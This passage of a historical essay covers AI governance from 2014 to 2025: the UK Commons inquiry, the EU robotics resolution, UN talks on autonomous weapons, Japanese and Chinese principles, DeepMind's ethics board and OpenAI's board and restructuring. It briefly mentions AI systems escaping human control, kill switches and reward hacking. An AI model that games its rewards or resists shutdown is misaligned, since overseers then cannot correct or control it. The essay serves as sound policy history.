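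Cotton-Barratt, who appeared later that day, said that across several surveys the average expert put even odds on human-level AI somewhere between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10 percent chance in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be too optimistic about it, but thought they still knew the technology better than outsiders. This was a fair summary of the evidence available in May 2016, although Grace and her colleagues were then collecting answers that would show how much such dates depend on how the question is worded.

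Blackwood then asked what legislators should be doing. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early to attempt a definitive answer to the long-term questions. He advised them to check that any rules they made for the AI of the next few years would still work if systems became far more capable. He said that rules tend to last once they are made, and that other countries might copy good ones.

This advice adds to the White House's argument that the same policies made sense whether or not the fears were justified, because two rules can be equally good for present systems but very different for later ones. For example, a law that let any machine work unsupervised once it had fewer accidents than people would be sensible for cars. But a system that ran a national power grid might pass the same test for years and then cause a disaster. Cotton-Barratt suggested a more durable principle, letting machines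 make small decisions alone but requiring them to consult a person about important ones.

Several MPs asked how anyone could verify the behaviour of a system that learns. Cotton-Barratt answered that researchers understood the algorithms but not how the resulting systems made particular decisions. Nobody could explain how AlphaGo chose its moves, for example. He also pointed out that transparency comes in degrees. A program's developers may understand it when its users do not, and the public may understand it even less.

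Blackwood asked whether it was too early for research on this or whether too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said it was mostly a shortage of people, and admitted that this was unusual. With most technologies it is better to wait, because researchers learn more from a machine that exists than from one they have to imagine. He thought AI was an exception only because its effects could be so extreme. This is a more careful case for early work than the public warnings had made, and it partly answers Andrew Ng's doubts, since early research may well be inefficient and still be worth doing.

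Cotton-Barratt said that researchers on value alignment were still drawing up lists of questions, and that reasonable people disagreed about how hard it would be to make machines act in people's interests. He did not think the Government should assume that it would be easy, and he asked it to support academic research, including work by lawyers and social scientists. Cotton-Barratt, who had an interest in the matter as a fellow of one of the British centres, also told the MPs that Britain led the world in this field and that he knew of no comparable academic centres abroad.

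### How much of this reached the report

The Science and Technology Committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on transparency, privacy and Britain's lead in the field, but not on the dates. In its introduction, it noted the continuing debate about whether general AI was possible and when it might arrive, and quoted the 2014 warning by Hawking and his co-authors. It also described work by DeepMind and Oxford researchers on a "kill switch" for AI systems, a topic Bostrom had called interruptibility when he wrote to the White House.

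Other witnesses raised the problem of control in more practical terms. Innovate UK, the Government's innovation agency, wrote that there were "no clear paths" for checking autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. Michael Osborne, who taught machine learning at Oxford, said that researchers had concentrated on slightly improving scores in well-defined tasks, such as labelling images, and had treated understanding the results as secondary. Although neither was discussing superintelligence, their evidence supports the White House's view that present and future systems share some problems.

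Witnesses disagreed about regulation, much as those in the United States had. Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory argued that people trust airlines because the industry is heavily regulated and investigators study every accident. TechUK, a trade association, feared that too much regulation at that stage could stall innovation and make Britain lose its lead. The Law Society said that if Parliament leaves the rules on liability to judges, the law develops only after something has gone wrong, at great expense to the people involved.

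The MPs concluded that it was too soon for sector-wide rules but that careful scrutiny had to begin immediately. They listed six issues to monitor, which were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety. They did not mention superintelligence or the loss of human control in their conclusions.

### The visit to DeepMind

On 6 June 2016 Blackwood and two other members, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman, visited DeepMind in London. Mustafa Suleyman, one of its founders, presented the company's work, and Demis Hassabis then joined him to answer questions. The MPs saw a video of a program that had learned to play old Atari games better than people. They also heard that commentators had first taken some of AlphaGo's moves for mistakes, and that Lee Sedol had won every game since his match against it.

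The visit came a few weeks after newspapers reported that DeepMind had access to patient records at London hospitals. Warman had raised the story with Cotton-Barratt in May. During the visit, the company described an app that helps doctors spot acute kidney injury, and explained that the app did not use AI.

The published note covers ethics and safety in two short paragraphs. DeepMind was talking to other companies about standards and best practices, a sign of the joint industry body that appeared in September. On safety, the note mentions "safe exploration", one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out two weeks later. The note does not record any discussion of DeepMind's ethics board, although the MPs' report named the board as an example of companies setting up their own frameworks. The visit gave the MPs a better idea of what AI could do, but it was hardly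 an inspection, because DeepMind chose what to show them.

### Two models for a commission

In their joint submission, FHI, CSER and their partners proposed a "Warnock-style" commission. Mary Warnock, a philosopher, chaired a government committee on fertility treatment and embryo research from 1982 to 1984. It proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made both law in 1990. Jennings also recommended this example to the MPs, and contrasted it with genetically modified plants, where he thought nobody had involved the public early enough.

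The comparison has limits. The first child conceived by IVF was born in 1978, so Warnock's committee was studying a technique that already worked, whereas a commission on general AI would have to make rules for something nobody had built. Warnock's 14-day limit was also easy to state and check, but nobody in 2016 had a similar measure of how dangerous an AI system was.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, preferred a permanent body. Its chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, complained that nobody had the job of working out what needed to be done, and in February 2016 he proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission. It would have powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which investigated environmental problems from 1970 until the Government abolished it in 2011.

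The choice between the models depends partly on how someone expects AI to develop. A temporary inquiry can give a subject its full attention and settle a disputed question, but its conclusions would soon be out of date in a field that changes every year. A standing commission can revise its advice, but a change of government or spending cuts can end it, as had already happened to the commission Mulgan chose as his example.

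The MPs recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute. It would have three jobs:

- to establish principles for developing and using AI
- to advise the Government on any regulation needed, including "limits to its progression"
- to run a wide programme of public dialogue

In 2016, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended setting up a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists and engineers, along with people from industry, charities and the public. It would work closely with a Council of Data Ethics, which the Government had already agreed to set up at the institute.

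This went further than Cotton-Barratt, the committee's expert on long-term risk, had gone when he spoke to it. Warman had asked him whether AI needed an ethics council separate from the one for data. Cotton-Barratt answered that the data council was probably enough for the time being, because both fields used the same kinds of algorithm, but that the Government might have to reconsider in a few years. His institute had been more ambitious in its written evidence.

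The second job is the most interesting for long-term risk. The commission was to study "potential" as well as recent developments, and it could have told ministers that some research should slow down or stop. None of the White House's recommendations gave anyone that task. But the MPs did not propose giving the commission its own budget or the power to demand information from companies. Altman and Scherer had both wanted developers to show their systems to a regulator. Without such a power, the commission would have had to rely on what companies were willing to show it of their unreleased systems, as the MPs did at DeepMind.

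### What became of the recommendation

Sir Alan Wilson, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, wrote to the committee on 21 October 2016, nine days after the report. According to Tech Monitor, he said that if the recommendation went ahead, the institute would "very much welcome the opportunity to lead the creation of the Commission". Stephen Metcalfe, who had become the committee's chair, said he was pleased that the institute was ready. Wilson's offer was conditional, the committee could only give advice, and the Government had not yet answered. Tech Monitor nevertheless called the offer a big step forward and wrote that the institute had agreed to work with the Government.

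There was already reason to doubt that the Government would act. In March 2015 a minister had promised to set up a leadership council for robotics, but it still did not exist when the MPs reported. The Government told them that "things have moved on since then". In a press notice that Wired-Gov published as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*, Tania Mathias, the committee's interim chair, said that government leadership had been lacking.

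In December 2016 the Government was asked in Parliament to assess which of the White House's recommendations applied to Britain. In its reply, which is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it pointed to two ongoing projects, the Royal Society's study of machine learning and its review of data governance with the British Academy. The Royal Society (2016) had drawn attention to the data review when it responded to the MPs' report on the day the report came out.

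On long-term risk, neither project was a substitute for the commission. One was about data. The other was about the potential of machine learning over the next five to ten years, as its chair, Peter Donnelly, explained in a statement from the Royal Society (2017). Most experts did not expect general AI within that time, so questions about superintelligence fell mostly outside the project's scope.

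The Government's formal reply appeared on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Ministers normally have two months to answer a select committee, but this reply took three. Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who led the academies' data review, welcomed a "signal" in the reply that the Government would draw on expertise to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. Nobody had set up the commission by 3 May 2017, when Parliament dissolved for a general election and the inquiry closed.

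In January 2017 Metcalfe and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, became co-chairs of a new All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. According to the Big Innovation Centre (2017), the group aimed to explore the technology's impact and implications. Such groups are informal and have no official powers. Clement-Jones then chaired the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* lists Bostrom as one of the three witnesses who answered its opening questions. The committee reported on 16 April 2018 and the Government replied on 28 June (UK Parliament, *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

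By then the Government had divided the work among new bodies. A Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise ministers and regulators on the ethics of data and AI. According to Wired-Gov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, one of its core tasks was to help design ways for organisations to share data, working with the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a new unit inside government. There was also an AI Council, which Computer Weekly described as an industry body. Tabitha Goldstaub, co-founder of an AI company, became its chair, and Hassabis became an adviser to the Office for AI.

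These bodies took on some of the work the MPs had asked for, especially on ethical principles. But they mainly aimed to spread the use of AI and data, and none had the specific task of advising on limits to AI's progress. Hassabis's appointment also shows how much the Government relied on the companies for expertise. He understood the technology better than almost anyone in Whitehall, and he ran one of the laboratories that any limits would have affected.

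In September 2018 the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, made Wilson the first executive chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which it had founded to make sure that data and AI "work for people and society". Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) called the institute an independent research and deliberative body. Its work covers much of the public dialogue the MPs had wanted, but ministers have no duty to answer a charity's advice on regulation.

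The Turing Institute might not have been a secure home for the commission either. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for technology, told it to put defence and national security at the centre of its work. BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that future government investment would depend on this, and that Kyle had suggested a change of leadership. A commission based at the institute might have had to advise ministers to restrain a technology that the institute had been told to promote.

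The Government later accepted that Britain needed some AI law. In a January 2025 reply to the Science and Technology Committee's successor, it promised to consult on binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models (SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025)). Its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill to introduce such rules.

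### The European Parliament's resolution on robotics

The MPs had noted that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee was also working on these questions. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote the committee's draft report on civil law rules for robotics, dated 31 May 2016. One sentence in the draft was more alarming than anything in the British or American reports. The full Parliament adopted a much milder version on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions.

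| | Draft report, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass human intellect | Within a few decades | In the long term |
| Danger | If nobody prepares, people might lose control of their own creation, and perhaps of their destiny and survival | Not mentioned |
| European agency for robotics and AI | Calls for its creation | Asks the European Commission to consider designating one |

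Members had some reason to remove the date, since the surveys gave only weak support for any particular one. But they also removed the reference to danger, so the final version mentions that AI might one day surpass human intellect without explaining why this matters to a law on robots.

The change mattered less than it may appear to, because both versions of the sentence were in the recitals, the opening paragraphs in which the Parliament gives its reasons but makes no requests. The Parliament dropped its most dramatic argument for human control but kept the demand for that control. Later in the final resolution, it said that people must have control over intelligent machines at all times, and in an appendix of model rules for designers it asked them to build in "kill switches".

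Most of the resolution was about more ordinary machines, such as self-driving cars, drones and robots that care for the elderly. Its central problem, which Scherer had also addressed, was how to compensate a victim when nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do. The Parliament suggested compulsory insurance, with a fund for cases the insurance did not cover. It also asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause.

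That idea received most of the publicity. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics signed an open letter against it. They thought it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, and that manufacturers might use it to escape responsibility. A robot has only the money someone gives it, so the victim would still depend on an insurer or a fund, and either can pay without anyone declaring the robot a person.

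The proposed agency would have supplied technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to the European Union and its member states. Like the British commission, it was to be advisory, but it would have served a market too large for most AI companies to ignore.

The European Parliament cannot draft laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission to propose one, and the Commission must give its reasons if it refuses. The Commission chose to review the existing law on defective products instead of creating the agency or the new legal status. In April 2018 it published a strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, which included more investment and a promise of ethical guidelines. The strategy was about present uses of AI. The Commission did not propose binding rules until 2021, in the bill that became the AI Act.

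### The United Nations

In May 2014, countries began meeting in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, a kind of AI that could choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. They held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons such as blinding lasers.

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns against certain weapons, described the discussions when he appeared beside Cotton-Barratt in May 2016. The British government said that its weapons would always be under human control. Moyes wanted "meaningful" human control, and he explained the difference to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee with a series of cases:

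1. A commander chooses one particular object and the weapon strikes it. Human control is clear.
2. The commander chooses a type of object within a certain area, and the weapon strikes whatever it finds of that type. There is still some control, but it is less specific.
3. The weapon carries a long list of target types and searches a wide area for a long time. The commander can no longer predict where it will strike.

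The last case also creates a legal problem. Under the laws of war, a commander has to judge whether each attack is proportionate by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. If a single weapon can move across a country and destroy one vehicle after another, all of those strikes might count as one attack. The commander would then make only one judgement, in advance, about places they knew little about. Moyes argued that the law would remain in force but lose much of its effect.

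At a meeting in November 2015, British representatives said they were "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation" and considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, the Science and Technology Committee reported. Moyes replied that countries already interpret that law differently. He argued that specific rules would give them all the same standard and discourage companies from developing weapons that the rules condemned.

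These talks had a forum, a treaty and regular meetings, which nobody working on superintelligence had. They also show how slowly such a process moves. Governments take decisions under the convention by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. After three years of informal meetings, they agreed in December 2016 to set up a formal group of experts to discuss the subject further, and the group first met in November 2017.

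The convention also covers only weapons, so a civilian laboratory's general AI was outside its scope, however dangerous it might become. When Blackwood asked about general AI, Moyes said that he had no idea how it would develop and that it was in many respects a separate issue. Cotton-Barratt saw a connection. He suggested that a decision to kill might be a "natural bright line", and that people should think carefully before letting machines cross it, even if doing so looked beneficial in the short term. A habit of keeping people in charge of such decisions could be useful later, when machines were much more capable.

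In October 2015, Georgia's mission to the UN and UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, hosted an event at UN headquarters in New York on AI and international security, including superintelligence. Bostrom and Tegmark spoke. It was a side event, which diplomats could attend but where they could not negotiate or vote. Its lasting result was a modest one. UNICRI began a programme on AI and robotics, and later opened a small centre for it in The Hague that focused mainly on crime and security.

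### Japan, the G7 and China

Japan made the most detailed international proposal of 2016. In late April, Sanae Takaichi, its minister for communications, presented eight principles for AI research to her G7 counterparts in Takamatsu: transparency, assistance to users, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The ministers did not adopt the list, but they agreed to continue the discussion with the help of the OECD.

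Of the principles in the draft guidelines that a Japanese expert group published in July 2017, controllability is the one that bears on long-term risk. Developers should test a system in a closed environment, such as a laboratory, before releasing it, and consider whether people could supervise it effectively and intervene by shutting it down or disconnecting it from networks. One of the dangers the group had in mind was reward hacking. The guidance was close to what Bostrom had asked the White House to fund and what Altman and Scherer had proposed for testing. It was voluntary. The Japanese government said it wanted guidance rather than regulation, so that rules would not hold back research.

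Principles of this kind are easy to agree on because they leave the difficult decisions open. A government can support controllability without saying how much control is enough, or what should happen to a system that falls short. The principles that the OECD's members adopted in May 2019 were also recommendations. Such agreements help somewhat with the race dynamic by giving developers in different countries a common vocabulary, but as recommendations they do not remove a developer's incentive to cut back on safety.

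China was not part of the G7, and its plans were mainly about growth. In May 2016 several ministries issued a three-year programme to build up a Chinese AI industry. It covered products, standards and funding. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the much more ambitious *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

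The Chinese plan identifies lost jobs, breaches of privacy and challenges to the law as risks of AI, and calls on officials to keep AI "safe and controllable". By 2025, China was to have its first laws and ethical standards for AI and a way to assess AI safety. Officials were to focus on AI's effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan does not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

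In a passage that comes closer, the State Council said it wanted China to take part in the global governance of AI and to study problems that all countries share, and gave "robot alienation" as the first example. The plan does not define the term. It could mean that robots no longer serve the purposes people made them for, which would be a loss of control in Bostrom's sense, or only that people become estranged from the machines that do their work. Either way, although the plan's main purpose was for China to overtake other countries, it named a subject on which China was willing to cooperate.

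## Oversight inside DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2016 no government had given a regulator the general right to inspect AI laboratories, so any decision to hold back a dangerous system would have to come from inside the company that built it. Two laboratories had planned for this, though neither plan survived in its original form. DeepMind's founders secured a promise of an ethics board when they sold the company to Google in 2014. OpenAI's founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 so that no owner could demand a financial return.

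### The ethics board in the Google sale

Google bought DeepMind on 26 January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The companies did not mention an ethics board when they announced the sale, and the public learned of the board from a leak to The Information, a technology news site, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early DeepMind investor, told the newspaper that Google's offer was not, to the best of his knowledge, the highest. He said DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee and advise the company. Tallinn had not taken part in the negotiations, and as a co-founder of CSER and FLI he had his own reasons to welcome the promise.

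Ten days after DeepMind's sale to Google, Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on an ethics board. They could not tell whether the board was an ordinary precaution or a last attempt to save humanity. Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013, including one with American military contracts, and people were already speculating about a connection.

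Hassabis said in an interview quoted by 9to5Google that the board would consider the possible downsides of advanced AI, although his programs were still playing Atari games. In 2016 Suleyman said that it would concentrate on fully general-purpose learning systems, and that the risks it was meant to address were decades away (Nature World News (2016)). The board was therefore intended for long-term risk, and the products DeepMind was already building for hospitals and for Google fell largely outside its scope. The founders also said that the terms of the sale ruled out military uses of their technology.

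In 2019, the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, which gave the ethics board control of any general AI that DeepMind built. If that is accurate, the founders had secured much more power for the board than most company ethics boards have. But the board could not use that power until general AI existed and someone had decided that it did.

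### What is known of its meetings

The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times over three years and received one answer on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said that the board had convened, that it was internal and discussed confidential matters, and that it was still mainly educating its members. He said nothing had happened yet that was worth announcing.

Later histories, including Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), describe a meeting that Musk hosted at SpaceX's headquarters in August 2015, which Google's leaders attended. This fits Hassabis's answer, but the histories do not describe a second meeting. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal quoted a former employee who said that the board had never existed or convened. Both accounts could be true if a group met once and Google then let the arrangement lapse, because an insider might well say that such a board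 never existed. Neither company has published a membership list or minutes that would settle the question.

The SpaceX meeting shows why the names mattered. Musk had invested in DeepMind, and by August 2015 he had also been discussing a rival laboratory with Altman for nearly three months. They announced it in December. An outsider who knew that Musk attended the meeting could have asked whether he should be hearing about DeepMind's plans. Without the names, outsiders could not look for such conflicts of interest, or judge whether the members were independent of Google and knew enough to question its researchers. They also did not know who could dismiss the members or whether Google had to follow the members' advice.

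DeepMind said in its defence that it wanted independent experts from outside AI, who needed a long time to learn about the field. Bostrom supported the company, telling The Guardian that a board for long-term questions should be done well rather than quickly, and that he could not think of another small company that had persuaded a large buyer to accept such oversight. These are fair reasons for a slow start and private discussions, but they don't explain why the membership had to be secret. Lucid.AI, a small company in Texas, had a six-person ethics board whose membership was public.

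Suleyman seems to have seen the problem. Nature World News reported that when someone asked him what gave Google the right to choose the members without oversight, he replied that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, exactly that question.

### The health panel and the ethics unit

DeepMind was much more open about a panel it set up in 2016 to review its work with British hospitals. The members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Donal O'Donoghue, who had led the health service's policy on kidney disease. They first met in June, and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman said DeepMind would not pay them or put them under contract, and that they could speak publicly about what they found.

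In 2018 DeepMind Health's independent review panel warned that DeepMind might gain too much power over health data, and asked the company to be clearer about its business model and its links with Google. The panel could embarrass the company but had no authority to stop a project or prevent its own closure. It ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over DeepMind's main health team.

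DeepMind launched a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, said it would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. They started from the premise that all uses of AI should remain under "meaningful human control", the phrase Richard Moyes had used about weapons. The outside Fellows advising the unit would include Bostrom and Ed Felten, who had led the White House inquiry.

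A few months before the launch, the British data regulator had found that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the patient records of about 1.6 million people. SiliconANGLE suggested that an ethics team inside the company might help prevent such misuse. Legassick and Harding, however, described a team that would study AI's effects and fund research by others. They did not claim that it could review or halt DeepMind's own projects.

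### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

While outsiders were asking about the ethics board, DeepMind's founders were seeking a stronger safeguard, legal independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the negotiations had lasted years. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, the founders described a plan for DeepMind to become a "global interest company", a legal category that did not exist. One possible form was a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders and is common among British charities.

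Under the plan, Google's parent company, Alphabet, would continue to pay for the research and would receive an exclusive licence to the results. In return, it would accept limits on their use, including a ban on uses in weapons and surveillance. This would have dealt with the main weakness of an ethics board, that the owner can ignore it, because an independent laboratory could have refused to hand over a dangerous system.

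DeepMind's dependence on Alphabet's money made this difficult. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. The founders were asking Alphabet to keep funding DeepMind on this scale while giving up control of it, and they had little leverage. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. A group made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

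In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. This arguably gave him more influence over safety than independence would have, since he now directed nearly all of Google's advanced AI research. Google DeepMind also has two councils led by Google employees. One reviews projects against the company's principles, and the other, under Shane Legg, DeepMind's third founder, covers the safety of general AI.

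DeepMind's founders had treated a ban on military use as a condition of the sale to Google. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In the announcement, which Hassabis helped write, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. This is a serious argument that many people who fear a Chinese lead in AI would accept. The public has no way to find out whether the founders' condition still applies.

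### Why OpenAI began as a non-profit

Altman proposed a new laboratory to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, somebody other than Google should develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at his investment company, Y Combinator. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up.

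A month later Altman sent Musk a plan for governing the laboratory. A five-person board would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when the answer was not obvious. He proposed himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as its members. He thought that whoever ran the laboratory should probably not sit on the board. The researchers' pay would not depend on what they built, which would remove one reason to hurry. Musk agreed to all of it.

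By November the plan had changed. The board would consist of Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet, who was leaving Google to lead the research. These three would then elect two outsiders. Altman wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and wanted employment contracts to refer to this rule. Of the safeguards either laboratory discussed in this period, this rule came closest to a veto that a board could have used in routine business. But it covered only release, so the laboratory could still build such a system and run it internally. Musk had doubts about the structure and suggested that an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it would probably be better.

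OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. As a non-profit, it would not need to make money for investors. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and that as many people as possible should have it. They worried about one company controlling a general AI, and thought Google, with DeepMind, was the most likely to do so.

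The announcement also said that donors had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the first few years. Musk proposed that figure after Greg Brockman, who was organising the launch, had a draft with a much smaller number. Musk told him that $100 million would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. OpenAI later said that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others (Fortune (2024)), which is roughly a seventh of the pledge in total.

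OpenAI's non-profit status had legal force. An American charity has no shareholders, and its directors must use its money and property for its stated purpose. If they don't, the state attorney general can take them to court. But non-profit status provides no funding. It also leaves the directors to judge what benefits humanity, and nobody outside the board can vote them out.

### What the founders said privately about openness

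In January 2016 an acquaintance wrote to Musk that open publication would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right policy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk wrote back to agree.

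Critics have treated this exchange as proof that the promise of openness was a recruiting slogan. The exchange is damaging because the public announcement contained no such warning. But the founders did not entirely hide their reservation. When a fact checker from *Wired* asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer saying it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Their reasoning also resembled that of Bostrom, who favoured openness in the near term and worried about its later effects.

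OpenAI acted on the reservation in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear that people would use it to produce misleading text. It released the model in stages, finishing that November. When it published GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret and cited both safety and commercial competition, whereas Sutskever's email had justified secrecy only on safety grounds.

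The emails reveal less about regulation. In his first message, Altman promised that the laboratory would "aggressively support all regulation". He and Musk were planning an open letter on the subject, and Altman suggested releasing it once the laboratory was running, when he expected more people to support it. Timing a public appeal to suit a new competitor of Google looks self-interested, though Altman had called for regulation on his blog before these emails.

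### Who would control it

The founders' hostility to DeepMind was stronger in private. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This counts as high enmity in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and OpenAI's founding also added a team to the race. Both changes usually increase the risk of disaster in that model, so the founders were accepting a more dangerous race to avoid a monopoly. Altman's first email contains a reply to this objection, which is that if somebody will build the technology whatever happens, a careful newcomer may be better than leaving the field to one company, though this depends on the newcomer remaining careful.

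In 2017 the founders concluded that donations would not be enough. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI needed to expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and to spend more every year. He believed, however, that general AI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk told Brockman that a non-profit had been the right structure at first but might not be now. Brockman and Sutskever agreed, and the group began to design a company.

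They could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, and wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He pictured the board growing to about 16 people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

A week later Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure gave him a path to absolute control of a general AI. He had said he did not want such control, but they said the negotiations had shown them how important it was to him. They wrote, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we". They thought it was a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator if he chose to, when they could find a structure that prevented it. The message is listed in The Tech Emails Files, an index of exhibits from the later trial.

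They questioned Altman's motives in the same letter. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether general AI was truly his main purpose. They also admitted that the prospect of getting rich in two or three years had kept them from objecting sooner. The letter's central point, that a founder's good intentions are no protection if the structure allows him to change his mind, applies to every design in this section.

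Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, and that they could either continue it as a non-profit or start something of their own. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. In early 2018 Musk endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research. His colleagues refused, and he left the board in February. The Tech Emails Files records that in December he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant at 0 percent.

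### Capped profits and the dismissal of Altman

In a charter published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building general AI before it did, and to help that project instead. The promise directly addressed the race between AI developers, but OpenAI kept the right to decide when the conditions for helping had been met.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors. The non-profit's board controlled the company, whose duty to the charter came before any duty to make a profit. The founders capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times. Either cap would matter only if the company became extremely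 profitable, and the founders expected general AI to make it so.

The rules were also meant to keep financial interests out of the board's decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and much more later, without receiving a seat on the board.

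On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. Altman and Brockman held the other two seats, and the four also removed Brockman as chairman that day.

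The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Microsoft offered to employ him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and they would probably have lost that chance if it had collapsed. Sutskever changed sides and signed too. Altman returned within five days, and of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

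Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which reported in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its authority after trust broke down, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They also concluded that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. That last finding is the company's strongest defence, since it means the board did not lose a fight over a dangerous system. It does little to show that oversight was working, though, because a board that cannot trust what the chief executive says is badly placed to notice a dangerous system.

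### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have owned shares but given up control. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. After discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control.

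OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The change also removed the caps on profit. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, although nearly all the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began.

The attorneys general obtained two conditions that matter for long-term risk. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can also require changes to a system or halt its release. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

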